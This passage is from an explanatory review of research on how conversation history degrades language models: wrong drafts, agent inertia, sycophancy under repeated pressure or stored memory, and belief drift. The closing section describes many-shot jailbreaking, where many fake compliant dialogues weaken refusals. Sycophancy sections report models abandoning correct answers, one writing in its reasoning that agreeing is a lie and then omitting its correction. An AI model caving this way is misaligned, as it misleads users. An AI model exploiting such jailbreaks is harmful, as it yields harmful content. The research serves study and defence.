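(The published single-message average for GPT-5.2 is 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

The mediator clearly helps, but this doesn't show that misunderstanding is the cause. Rewriting the conversation also removes the model's old answers, and one of the sample rules is that the mediator should ignore them, so we would also expect a gain if the problem were the model reusing those answers.

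The argument about missing information also applies better to real users than to this benchmark, where the user has stated every detail by the last message. Liu and colleagues support the argument by stating that models of all sizes degrade by about 60%, but in Laban and Hayashi's results, models keep roughly 60% of their score, with a range of 51% to 66%.

The two explanations are partly compatible. A model that mistakes silence for approval is both misreading the user and relying on its own answer. An experiment can separate the explanations by clarifying the request while leaving the old answers in place. Laban and Hayashi did this by restating the task, which recovered about half of the loss. Another way is to remove the old answers and leave the user's messages unchanged.

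### Taking the model's answers out

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, ran that opposite experiment on the split math problems. They kept the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, which partly restored accuracy. In some of the conversations where this corrected the answer, the model had originally invented a detail and reused it for several turns, or had concluded through faulty reasoning that the problem was impossible.

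The researchers also studied real conversations with chatbots, where a user can change the subject or ask for a revision. In one, the user received code for plotting complex data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14%) contained something wrongly carried over from earlier replies. The most common error was keeping the earlier approach when the user had asked for something else.

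To rule out length as the cause, Huang and colleagues took 96 of these replies and replaced the earlier model turns with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found no carried-over errors. This is largely to be expected, because the replacement had removed the earlier errors. The test doesn't show whether the new replies were better overall. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 apologized for the text the researchers had inserted, calling its earlier replies "unrelated garbage text".

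Results for more recent models are mixed. Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced their earlier replies with "Acknowledged". About a third of the conversations had ended clearly worse than the same task given in one message. Removing all the replies improved scores by an average of 0.027, which is probably only a small part of that loss. The gain may have been small because the user's messages stayed fixed. If a user had answered "yes" to a question from the model, removing the question made the answer meaningless.

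Li and colleagues then selected 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. On pass/fail tasks, 48% of the conversations had at least one replacement that turned failure into success. Almost any edit can change how a conversation continues, and with about six replies to try per conversation, a 10% chance of success for each replacement would produce nearly the same figure. The result therefore doesn't prove that a single reply caused the failure in each of those conversations.

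### Split questions with document search

Many chat systems search a collection of documents before they answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 factual questions that require several linked facts. They split each question into pieces and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by how well the words matched the reference answer. Scores fell by 5.1 points (11.7%) when the question came in pieces. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

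They also tested the pieces as a list in one message. Averaged over the search methods, replacing the original question with the list lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and turning the list into a conversation raised them by about 0.6. The average loss therefore came entirely from the new wording, which led to worse search results. The new wording lowered the score of a simple keyword search by 11.7 points, but lowered the scores of three methods that first have a model pick out the important names and terms by only 1.4 to 2.8.

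The conversation allowed several searches and counted only the best answer, which could hide some of the harm. Without search, the new wording lowered scores by 2.5 points and the conversation lowered them by another 1.5. These losses are small compared with those reported by Laban and Hayashi, perhaps because a short factual answer gives later turns less to build on than a program does.

Even when both versions had found every relevant document, the conversations scored 11.6 points lower. Handa and Azad attribute this to a failure to combine evidence from different turns. But in their setup, the model reads only the documents found for the current message, so it has to rely on its earlier replies for evidence from previous searches. Some of that evidence may have been missing from the context because the replies didn't mention it.

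The loss also varies between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores and lost 5.4 points in conversation, while Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7.

### Wrong drafts in the context

When a user gives a task over several turns, the model's early answer may be wrong only because the user hasn't yet given all the information. To avoid this, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, stated the whole problem at once and added one or two wrong solutions. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in math, science, code and puzzles. The wrong solutions came from a few open-weight models, and the prompt included an instruction for each tested model to check them individually before solving the problem.

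The researchers kept only problems that the models supplying the drafts sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. For the 2024 AIME math competition, this left 10 of 30 problems, which each model attempted 16 times:

| | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
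| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

With one draft, GPT-5 got only one fewer answer right out of 160, but one draft lowered its accuracy by about six points on both the 2025 AIME problems and another 2025 competition. GPT-OSS-20B lost two thirds of its accuracy. Repeatedly revising its own solutions gradually lowered that model's accuracy, while taking the most common answer from separate attempts raised it.

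These numbers apply to problems of medium difficulty, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. The study also didn't compare the draft with irrelevant text of the same length, and unrelated text alone can shorten a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy. The researchers had to look at the solutions to find out whether the draft's content mattered.

### Copied structure

The researchers used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation where two branches join. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes (adding, removing or relabeling a point) that turns one tree into the other.

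For example, suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25 instead of 24. The solution (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) groups the numbers the same way and changes one operation, so its distance from the draft is 1. The solution 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) groups them differently and is further away. Both solutions are correct, so a small distance suggests that the model borrowed from the draft but doesn't mean the answer is wrong.

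After reading a wrong draft, models produced solutions that resembled it more than their solutions without it did, and the resemblance extended beyond the final answer. The extra length of the prompt can't easily explain this, because irrelevant text wouldn't push a model toward one particular arrangement of the numbers.

Cheng and colleagues clearly told the model that the draft was incorrect and warned against copying it. Accuracy still fell on most tasks, and the Game of 24 solutions stayed closer to the draft. The label would help an ideal solver by ruling out one answer, but it doesn't identify the faulty step, and the draft remains in the context for the model to draw on.

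Some models did no better when they found the error themselves. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% in the attempts where it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, compared with 51.9% without a draft. Two Nemotron models recovered much more and sometimes exceeded their scores without a draft. The researchers picked out these attempts afterward, so the attempts may involve an unusual mix of problems, but some models are evidently still influenced by an error after recognizing it.

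The result differs from that of Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where reasoning before answering protected Qwen3 models from their past errors. Each turn of that task brought a new sum, whereas a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, so the model can reuse more of it.

### Agents that imitate their own actions

An agent's history consists largely of its own actions, which closely resemble the worked examples people put into prompts. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents treat these actions as examples to imitate and continue the pattern even when it isn't working.

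They examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one. At the twentieth token of a new reply, for example, the model gave extra weight to tokens near the twentieth position in earlier replies. This is consistent with the model imitating those replies but doesn't prove it, because an agent's replies often share a format, so tokens in the same position tend to serve the same function.

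The effect on performance is clearer. The researchers tested three models without separate reasoning in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks, online shopping and games. One round is a message from the environment and the agent's reply. With periodic clearing, the history grew to 12 rounds and then shrank to the latest one:

| | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
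| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

In the maze, Qwen scored 39 with its full history and 83 with periodic clearing. Periodic clearing and the six-round limit leave histories of about the same average length, so length alone can't explain why Qwen and GPT-4o-mini do better with clearing. Clearing may help because it leaves the agent with almost no pattern to continue.

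Clearing the history can also lower scores. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with its full history than with clearing, both on the household tasks (62.0 vs. 54.5) and in the online shop (45.5 vs. 39.8). An agent that forgets which rooms it has searched may have to search them again.

### What the remedies cost

Removing earlier replies works best when the next step doesn't depend on them. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B could keep a running total for longer when it was given fewer of its recent turns, but this worked because each step needs only the latest total. In one test from *Hy-MultiTurn*, a 2026 benchmark, models continued conversations that GPT-5.5 had written. Those histories improved later replies in one kind of task, apparently because GPT-5.5 had restated requirements that were easy to overlook, and removing its replies eliminated the benefit. In other tasks, the models'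 own earlier replies caused the errors.

In the real conversations, Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping it in full. About 36% of the users' later messages needed no history at all, which helps explain why one sentence was enough. For agents, a summary helped little more than clearing the history did. In a web research task, agents given only a summary and the latest information answered early more than twice as often as agents given only the latest information, but 37% of their early answers were right, compared with 56% without the summary. The researchers suspect that errors in the summary misled the agents.

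Restating the task takes little effort. In Handa and Azad's conversations, it fully made up for the loss when the system used one of the search methods that pick out names and terms. It helped only partly in the tasks of Laban and Hayashi, where the old answers remained in the context.

Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning the wrong drafts before the model used them. In one version, the model revised the draft. In the other, it wrote a fresh plan and kept only the steps of the draft that seemed correct and useful. These are GPT-OSS-20B's results, all without the instruction to check the draft:

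| | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (2025) | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Code reasoning | 61.3% | 45.1% | 61.2% | 49.7% |

Both methods helped, but neither was best on every task. They also at least double the computation, and using the extra computation for a new attempt may work just as well.

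Training can change how a model treats its history. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples in which it reused a correct draft or started over after finding an error. When given a wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 ones. But the trained model made worse use of correct drafts.

Chen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for giving the same final answer it would have given if the whole task had come in one message. Part of the reward is the average probability (a geometric mean over tokens) that the original model assigns to the new answer, given only the complete request. The method also applies when a user corrects a detail, where waiting to answer wouldn't have helped. They report better results than with standard fine-tuning, and the improvement carried over from math to code. The method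 assumes the answer to the complete request is better, so they trained only on conversations where this was true.

Wan and colleagues had an agent choose each action twice, once with a long history and once with a short one, and trained it to prefer the choice made with the short history. With periodic clearing of the history, this training raised Qwen's average score from 68.9 to 72.5 but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

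Users can combine two of the remedies by starting a new conversation and giving the whole task in one message. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new chat. The user should check this summary before pasting it, because a model that has mistaken its own assumptions for the user's requirements could include those assumptions, which would then look like part of the request.

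## Sycophancy that builds up over a conversation

The errors discussed so far have mostly come from the model, but they can also come from the user. When someone insists on a false claim, the claim stays in the context next to the model's answer, and the model may come to agree with it. The pressure can come from a single objection in the latest message, repeated objections over many turns, or information about the user that the application has stored. Only the last two cause carryover, because they act through text that comes before the current message.

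### A single objection

Suppose a user 2,000 meters above sea level asks at what temperature water boils there, and the model answers about 93 °C. If the user replies "I think it's 100", that adds almost no evidence, and the model should keep its answer. If the user replies that a thermometer in the boiling pot reads 97, the model should ask about the altitude and the thermometer. Similarly, if the model has advised against quitting a job without savings, a signed offer from another employer is a good reason to change the advice, but "you're too cautious" is a poor one. A useful test in both cases is whether the message would persuade a competent person who had no wish to please the user.

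In real conversations, sycophancy is more common when the user pushes back. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user didn't.

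This correlation doesn't establish that pushback causes sycophancy. People may push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude would have flattered them anyway, or they may push back because Claude has already flattered them. Longer conversations also leave more room for both pushback and sycophancy. The classifier also looked for whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion in a conversation where nobody challenges it.

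The sycophancy rate was nine percentage points higher in conversations with pushback than in those without, and the mix of broad topics probably explains little of that gap. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and about 15% of the others, so relationship advice made up roughly 16% of the conversations with pushback and 11% of those without. That difference would raise the sycophancy rate by only about one point. Anthropic suggests that frequent pushback contributes to the high rate in relationship advice, but by the same figures it adds only about half a point, since pushback is just six points more common there.

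### What a flip rate hides

To measure what an objection causes, a researcher can replay the same conversation without it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 such replays with 11 models. Each contained a question, an earlier answer (usually the model's own), one sentence from the user and a request to answer again. The control left out the user's sentence and kept everything else. They defined the effect as

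effect = P(answer changes | with the sentence) − P(answer changes | without it)

Many studies report only a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes after pushback. But models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this up to 26% of the time on the harder arithmetic questions, and the flip rate would count those changes as sycophancy.

The type of pushback matters too. On 240 short moral cases, some sentences stated the opposite opinion and others challenged the answer without stating one. These are the effects in percentage points of a fairly confident opinion and a mild challenge:

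| | Opposite opinion | Challenge only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten models, sycophancy rankings from the two types of pushback, opinions and challenges, were essentially unrelated (average rank correlation −0.01). For example, a test that used only opinions would rank GPT-5 mini as far more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5, while a test that used only challenges would reverse the order.

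The answer format also affects the result. When the models had to answer yes or no, the two rankings became more similar, but pressure also pushed many models toward answering "no". "No" means "acceptable" if the question is whether an action was wrong, and "wrong" if the question is whether it was acceptable. In a test with only one wording, part of this shift toward "no" would look like a change of opinion.

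Models were most easily swayed on cases they already judged inconsistently. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every moral case 21 times without pressure. The effect of an opposite opinion was about 40 points larger on cases where these judgments were divided than on cases where all 21 agreed. Some of this is reasonable, since even weak evidence can tip a close call. The 17.5-point effect on cases where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict every time is harder to justify. In one of those cases, a person poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 judgments and again in the control, but called it wrong after one sentence of opinion from the user.

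Moral cases have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic questions, where they could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or just giving in. The model had to follow two counters through a series of steps and say whether one of them ended above a given value. After most polite forms of pushback, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies that showed calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and about nine in ten of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. The model changed wrong answers far more often than right ones.

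When the user stated an opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. When it showed no working, it switched in 98% of cases. In one reply it announced a recalculation but didn't show one, and gave a new wrong value. A flip rate counts changes from right and wrong answers together, so a model that checks its work can get the same score as one that gives in.

### Follow-up turns that imitate an agent's work

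An agent often gets feedback partway through a task or reviews its own draft. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, calls these loops scaffolding and argues that they make sycophancy worse. The experiment imitated the loops with follow-up messages and gave the models no tools or longer task. Six older models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. These are the average accuracies:

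| Follow-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| "Are you sure?" | 58.6% |
| User asserts the opposite | 54.2% |
| Model lists arguments for and against, then decides | 56.9% |

The contradiction reduced accuracy the most, and accuracy fell in all six models. Accuracy still fell by 3.5 points in the last row, which involves no user opinion. Part of the loss may therefore come from reconsidering a hard question rather than from sycophancy.

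Jittham's main measure is the share of reviews a model calls genuine, which is a poor measure of agreement here because the user always contradicted the model. GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of the reviews genuine at first, and that share rose to 96.5% even though the user nearly always argued that the reviews were fake.

The reported numbers also conflict. Models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. With only two possible answers, accuracy should have fallen by 13.3 points, but it fell by 6.3. The study supports the narrower claim that contradicting a model can lower its accuracy on a task like this one, but it is weak evidence of how much sycophancy a working agent would show.

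### Repeated pressure

Repeating a claim doesn't make it better evidence. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a claim from a user who is right 60% of the time raised the probability of answer B from 20% to 27%. If the same user repeats the claim nine more times, the probability should stay at 27%, because all ten statements come from one belief. A model that treated them as ten independent opinions would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability of B to 94%. A new measurement or a reliable document in the tenth message would still be a good reason to update.

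When a user objects to advice, the first objection can contain new information about what the user values. Suppose the model advises against lending money to a brother who hasn't repaid two earlier loans, and the user answers that family matters more than money. The model might then suggest lending an amount the user can afford to lose. Repeating the objection five more times doesn't make the brother more likely to repay, so a model that starts calling the loan safe is being sycophantic.

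Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long models hold out. Their 200 conversations per model began with questions that contained a hidden false claim or a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never gave in and wrote a new argument after each reply, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy or plain disagreement. A turn here is one user message and its reply. Each conversation ended when the model stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth, which the researchers call a collapse, or after 25 turns. These are the cumulative collapse rates for the four commercial models:

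| | False claims, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |

The rates for false claims include questions that the model didn't answer correctly in its first reply (2% to 8% for these models). Those cases show a lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score. A human agreed with its collapse verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

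In one conversation, the simulated user believed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. It held firmly to this at turn 9 but gave in at turn 12. In its written reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

When DeepSeek gave in to a false claim, its reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it did so in half of the cases where reasoning was available. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models choose to please the user despite knowing better. The reasoning does rule out simple forgetting in many conversations, but it is weaker evidence of a motive because it may omit whatever decided the answer.

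The collapse rates can also miss harmful agreement. In one conversation about a stereotype of Vietnamese people as thieves, the model declined to endorse the stereotype but told the user to act as if it were true. This didn't count as a collapse, so the researchers recorded such advice separately.

### Whether the pressure adds up

Cumulative rates rise even when the risk per turn is constant, so the hazard is again the better measure of how risk changes over a conversation. Of the Claude Sonnet 5 conversations about false claims that were still holding at the start of each range, 40% collapsed in turns 2 to 5, 34% in turns 6 to 10, 21% in turns 11 to 15 and 7% in turns 16 to 20. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 23%, 27%, 15% and 11%. Only Gemini had a large rise, from 48% in turns 2 to 5 to 86% in turns 6 to 10.

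For most of these models, a collapse was no more likely in later turns than in early ones. A falling risk of collapse doesn't rule out a buildup, because the claims that are easiest to give up drop out first. But Tang and colleagues also found that a weakening answer didn't reliably predict a later collapse, which is evidence against steady erosion. Simhi and colleagues found that sycophantic answers tend to follow one another, but *SPINE* stops at the first collapse, so it can't show whether one leads to more.

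The way the user argues affects how often the model gives in. For DeepSeek on the false claims, four prewritten follow-ups produced a collapse rate of 20% by turn 5. The rate rose to 33% when the simulated user could adapt the same four strategies to the model's replies, and to 50% when it could choose from the full set of tactics. Testing with a short fixed script can therefore make a model look much firmer than it would be with a determined person.

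Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened on 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 22% of the turns that used plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its tactics as the conversation went on, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

To test whether pressure builds up over a conversation, a researcher could take the message that led a model to abandon its answer at turn 12 and send it right after the model's first answer. If the model abandoned its answer just as often, the message alone would explain the change. If the model kept its answer, the ten rounds of argument in between would have mattered.

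### What the application knows about the user

Many chat applications store notes about a user and add them to later conversations, which can be useful. If the notes identify the user as a nurse, the model can explain how a drug works in more technical terms, but the maximum safe dose stays the same. If someone who dislikes conflict asks whether they were wrong to cancel on a friend, the model might suggest apologizing by letter, but the dislike of conflict doesn't determine whether they owe an apology. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, adds a case specific to stored memory, in which the model agrees with a user's false recollection of something that isn't in its notes.

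For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversation histories from 38 students, who used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, always in the same conversation. Each student sent 90 queries on average, and the conversations averaged 34,416 tokens. The researchers then placed these histories before ten requests for advice and compared the answers with those from a fresh context.

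The requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases, the forum had decided they were. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human raters about 82% of the time.

Besides the full history, the researchers tried a short profile of the student's personality, which a model had extracted from the conversation, and unrelated conversations of the same length as the student's own. The first column gives the sycophancy rate in a fresh context, and the others give the change in percentage points:

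| | Fresh context | Unrelated history | Student's own history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 |

The changes that Jain and colleagues report with a percent sign are percentage points, because they come from a linear regression on a 0-or-1 outcome. Gemini's "+45%" is therefore a rise from 30% to roughly 75%, whereas a relative increase of 45% would reach only about 44%. The changes of six points or less could be due to chance, except those for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 had no significant change with either the student's history or the profile, although the profile's effect was about six points in a combined analysis of all the context types.

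The large effects of the profiles are hard to interpret because the profiles, unlike the full histories, came with an instruction to answer according to the user's personality. Some of the extra agreement may come from this instruction, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the stored information.

### What unrelated history implies

Three of the five models became more agreeable even after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student, so knowledge of the user can't explain that change. The cause could be the length of the conversation, or the model could be continuing the cooperative tone of many helpful answers.

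A comparison with a fresh context can therefore overstate the effect of personal information. Gemini's agreement rose by 12 points after the student's own history but also by 9 after unrelated text, so only about 3 points can be attributed to anything specific to the student. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the student's history added nothing beyond the effect of unrelated text. GPT-5.1's agreement, by contrast, was more than ten points higher after the student's history than after unrelated text of the same length, a difference that a comparison with a fresh context alone would have missed. Llama's figures are less certain because it wrote nonsense after 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the students' own, and the researchers excluded those cases.

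Unrelated text doesn't always increase agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written for invented users. They counted agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt, so a model lost nothing by agreeing with a sound claim. These are the average changes from a context without personal information:

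| Added context | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user, directly before the message | +7.0 points |
| The same profile, then a long conversation about science and math | +2.4 points |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Conversation about science and math alone | −1.5 points |

A different person's profile, placed directly before the message, had little effect. This suggests that the match between the profile and the message matters, not just the presence of personal details. But conversations with a different person also raised agreement slightly, so some of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the particular user.

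All 14 models agreed more when they had the matching profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase is much smaller than the largest effects in the study by Jain and colleagues, which used different models, a different instruction and a different definition of sycophancy.

### Memories that lose the correction

How an application stores a conversation can matter more than what the user said in it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) wrote short conversations in which a user expressed a misconception to an assistant. The model later answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject, with either the full conversation in its context or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted.

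The researchers looked at questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly in a fresh context, and counted how often it switched to the answer that the misconception favored. The first column shows how often this happened when they simply asked again:

| | Question alone | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 1.0% | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |
| Science and medicine | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

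The notes often kept the user's belief and dropped the assistant's objection to it. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (44%) or criticized it (42%). The rate fell to 7% if the user had accepted the criticism, probably because the user's own messages then included the change of mind.

Stored beliefs can also help. When the user was right and the model was initially wrong, the model gave the right moral answer 87% of the time with Mem0's notes and 72% with the full conversation, though these figures come from few questions. The model was still better at separating good beliefs from bad ones with the full conversation, adopting a wrong belief in only 16% of comparable conversations, compared with 44% with the notes.

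Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation. The rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%. Telling the model that its notes might contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 27%.

### Drift without a user to please

A model's stated opinions can change even when nobody is trying to change them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to support or oppose statements on 51 political issues, such as gun control. The models then read long texts by or about political thinkers, or did their own research on them, and answered again. These are the shares of answers that changed:

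| | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

After reading, the answers tended to move toward the politics of the text. Research had less effect, perhaps because the research agent mostly kept short excerpts and summaries. These changes are measured from the model's answers before the task, so some could be ordinary variation or an effect of length. Ordinary variation probably explains little of GPT-5's shift after reading, since only 1.7% of its answers changed after research.

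This drift isn't sycophancy in the usual sense, because the texts didn't express the user's opinion. It may be reasonable if a text makes a good argument. To test whether the arguments caused the drift, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each issue. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts, both in full and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the texts' general framing matters more than specific information.

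But in the same test, Grok 4 also changed 77% of its answers when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, and again changed 90% when it read 50 such sentences. The relevant sentences and the rest of the text were each enough to change the model's answers, so it is hard to attribute the effect to either one alone.

The study's best-known figure, a 54.7% change in GPT-5's stated beliefs, comes from a different experiment, in which GPT-5 debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds with another model that was trying to change its views. The figure therefore measures the effect of deliberate persuasion. When the other model used a set persuasion technique, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated opinions mostly in the early rounds, but the actions they chose kept shifting as the conversation continued. Someone who tested only stated opinions could conclude that the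 effect had leveled off while the models' choices were still changing.

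## Many examples in the prompt and the weakening of refusals

A model's refusals can weaken if the conversation history includes enough examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, even without any arguments or pressure.

### From five examples to 256

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asked a new harmful question. With Claude 2.0, five dialogues had no effect, but 256 consistently produced harmful answers. On requests for content such as deceptive or hateful text, the share of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest prompt they tried.

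They also asked models yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples of malevolent answers in the prompt were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B answer the same way.

Prompts this long had only recently become possible. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and by April 2024 some held a million or more.

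### A power law for surprise

If a model almost never complies, counting its harmful answers won't show whether a few examples have made it slightly more willing. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the model gave to a specific harmful answer. The surprise of an answer is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero when the model is certain to give the answer, and each extra unit makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely. The average surprise fell with the number of examples, n, according to a power law:

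surprise(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

K is the level that surprise never drops below, C is how far above that level it stands after one example, and α is how quickly it falls as examples accumulate. This invented illustration sets K to zero and gives the probability of the harmful answer:

| Examples | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 4 | 14% | 2% | 3% |
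| 16 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 7% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 10% |

With C = 4 and α = 0.5, the surprise after one example is 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. After 16 examples it is 4/√16 = 1, or 37%. Doubling C raises the number of examples needed to reach 37% from 16 to 64. In general, multiplying C by r multiplies the number needed by r^(1/α). Lowering α to 0.1 while keeping C at 4 raises the number needed to about a million. Raising K to 1 would keep the probability below 37% however many examples the prompt contained.

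These percentages make most sense for one-word answers. A model that will insult a user can do so in many ways, so any particular insult stays improbable. In the insult tests, the average surprise was around 100 even with many examples. The fall in surprise still shows that the insults become more likely as examples are added, but it can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers.

### Why more safety training only delayed the effect

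Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during standard safety training. C rose, but α hardly changed. The same happened when they trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples and tested them with up to 30. In the illustration, this is the change from the first column to the second. The model is much safer when the prompt contains one example, but it still gives the harmful answer when there are enough examples.

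A delay may be enough to protect a model if the required number of examples no longer fits in its context window. With α = 0.25, doubling C multiplies that number by 16. However, a longer context window or another jailbreak that lowers C could undo the gain. Anil and colleagues conclude that a lasting solution has to lower α or raise K.

Lowering α could have side effects, because the surprise of correct answers on harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions, also followed power laws. This suggests that refusals weaken through ordinary in-context learning, though different processes can produce curves of the same shape. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a larger α, so the models that learned fastest from useful examples could be the most vulnerable to harmful ones.

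The steady fall also differs from the bias in Temkit's study of repeated verdicts, which was about as large after five turns as after 50.

### Training a model to resist long prompts

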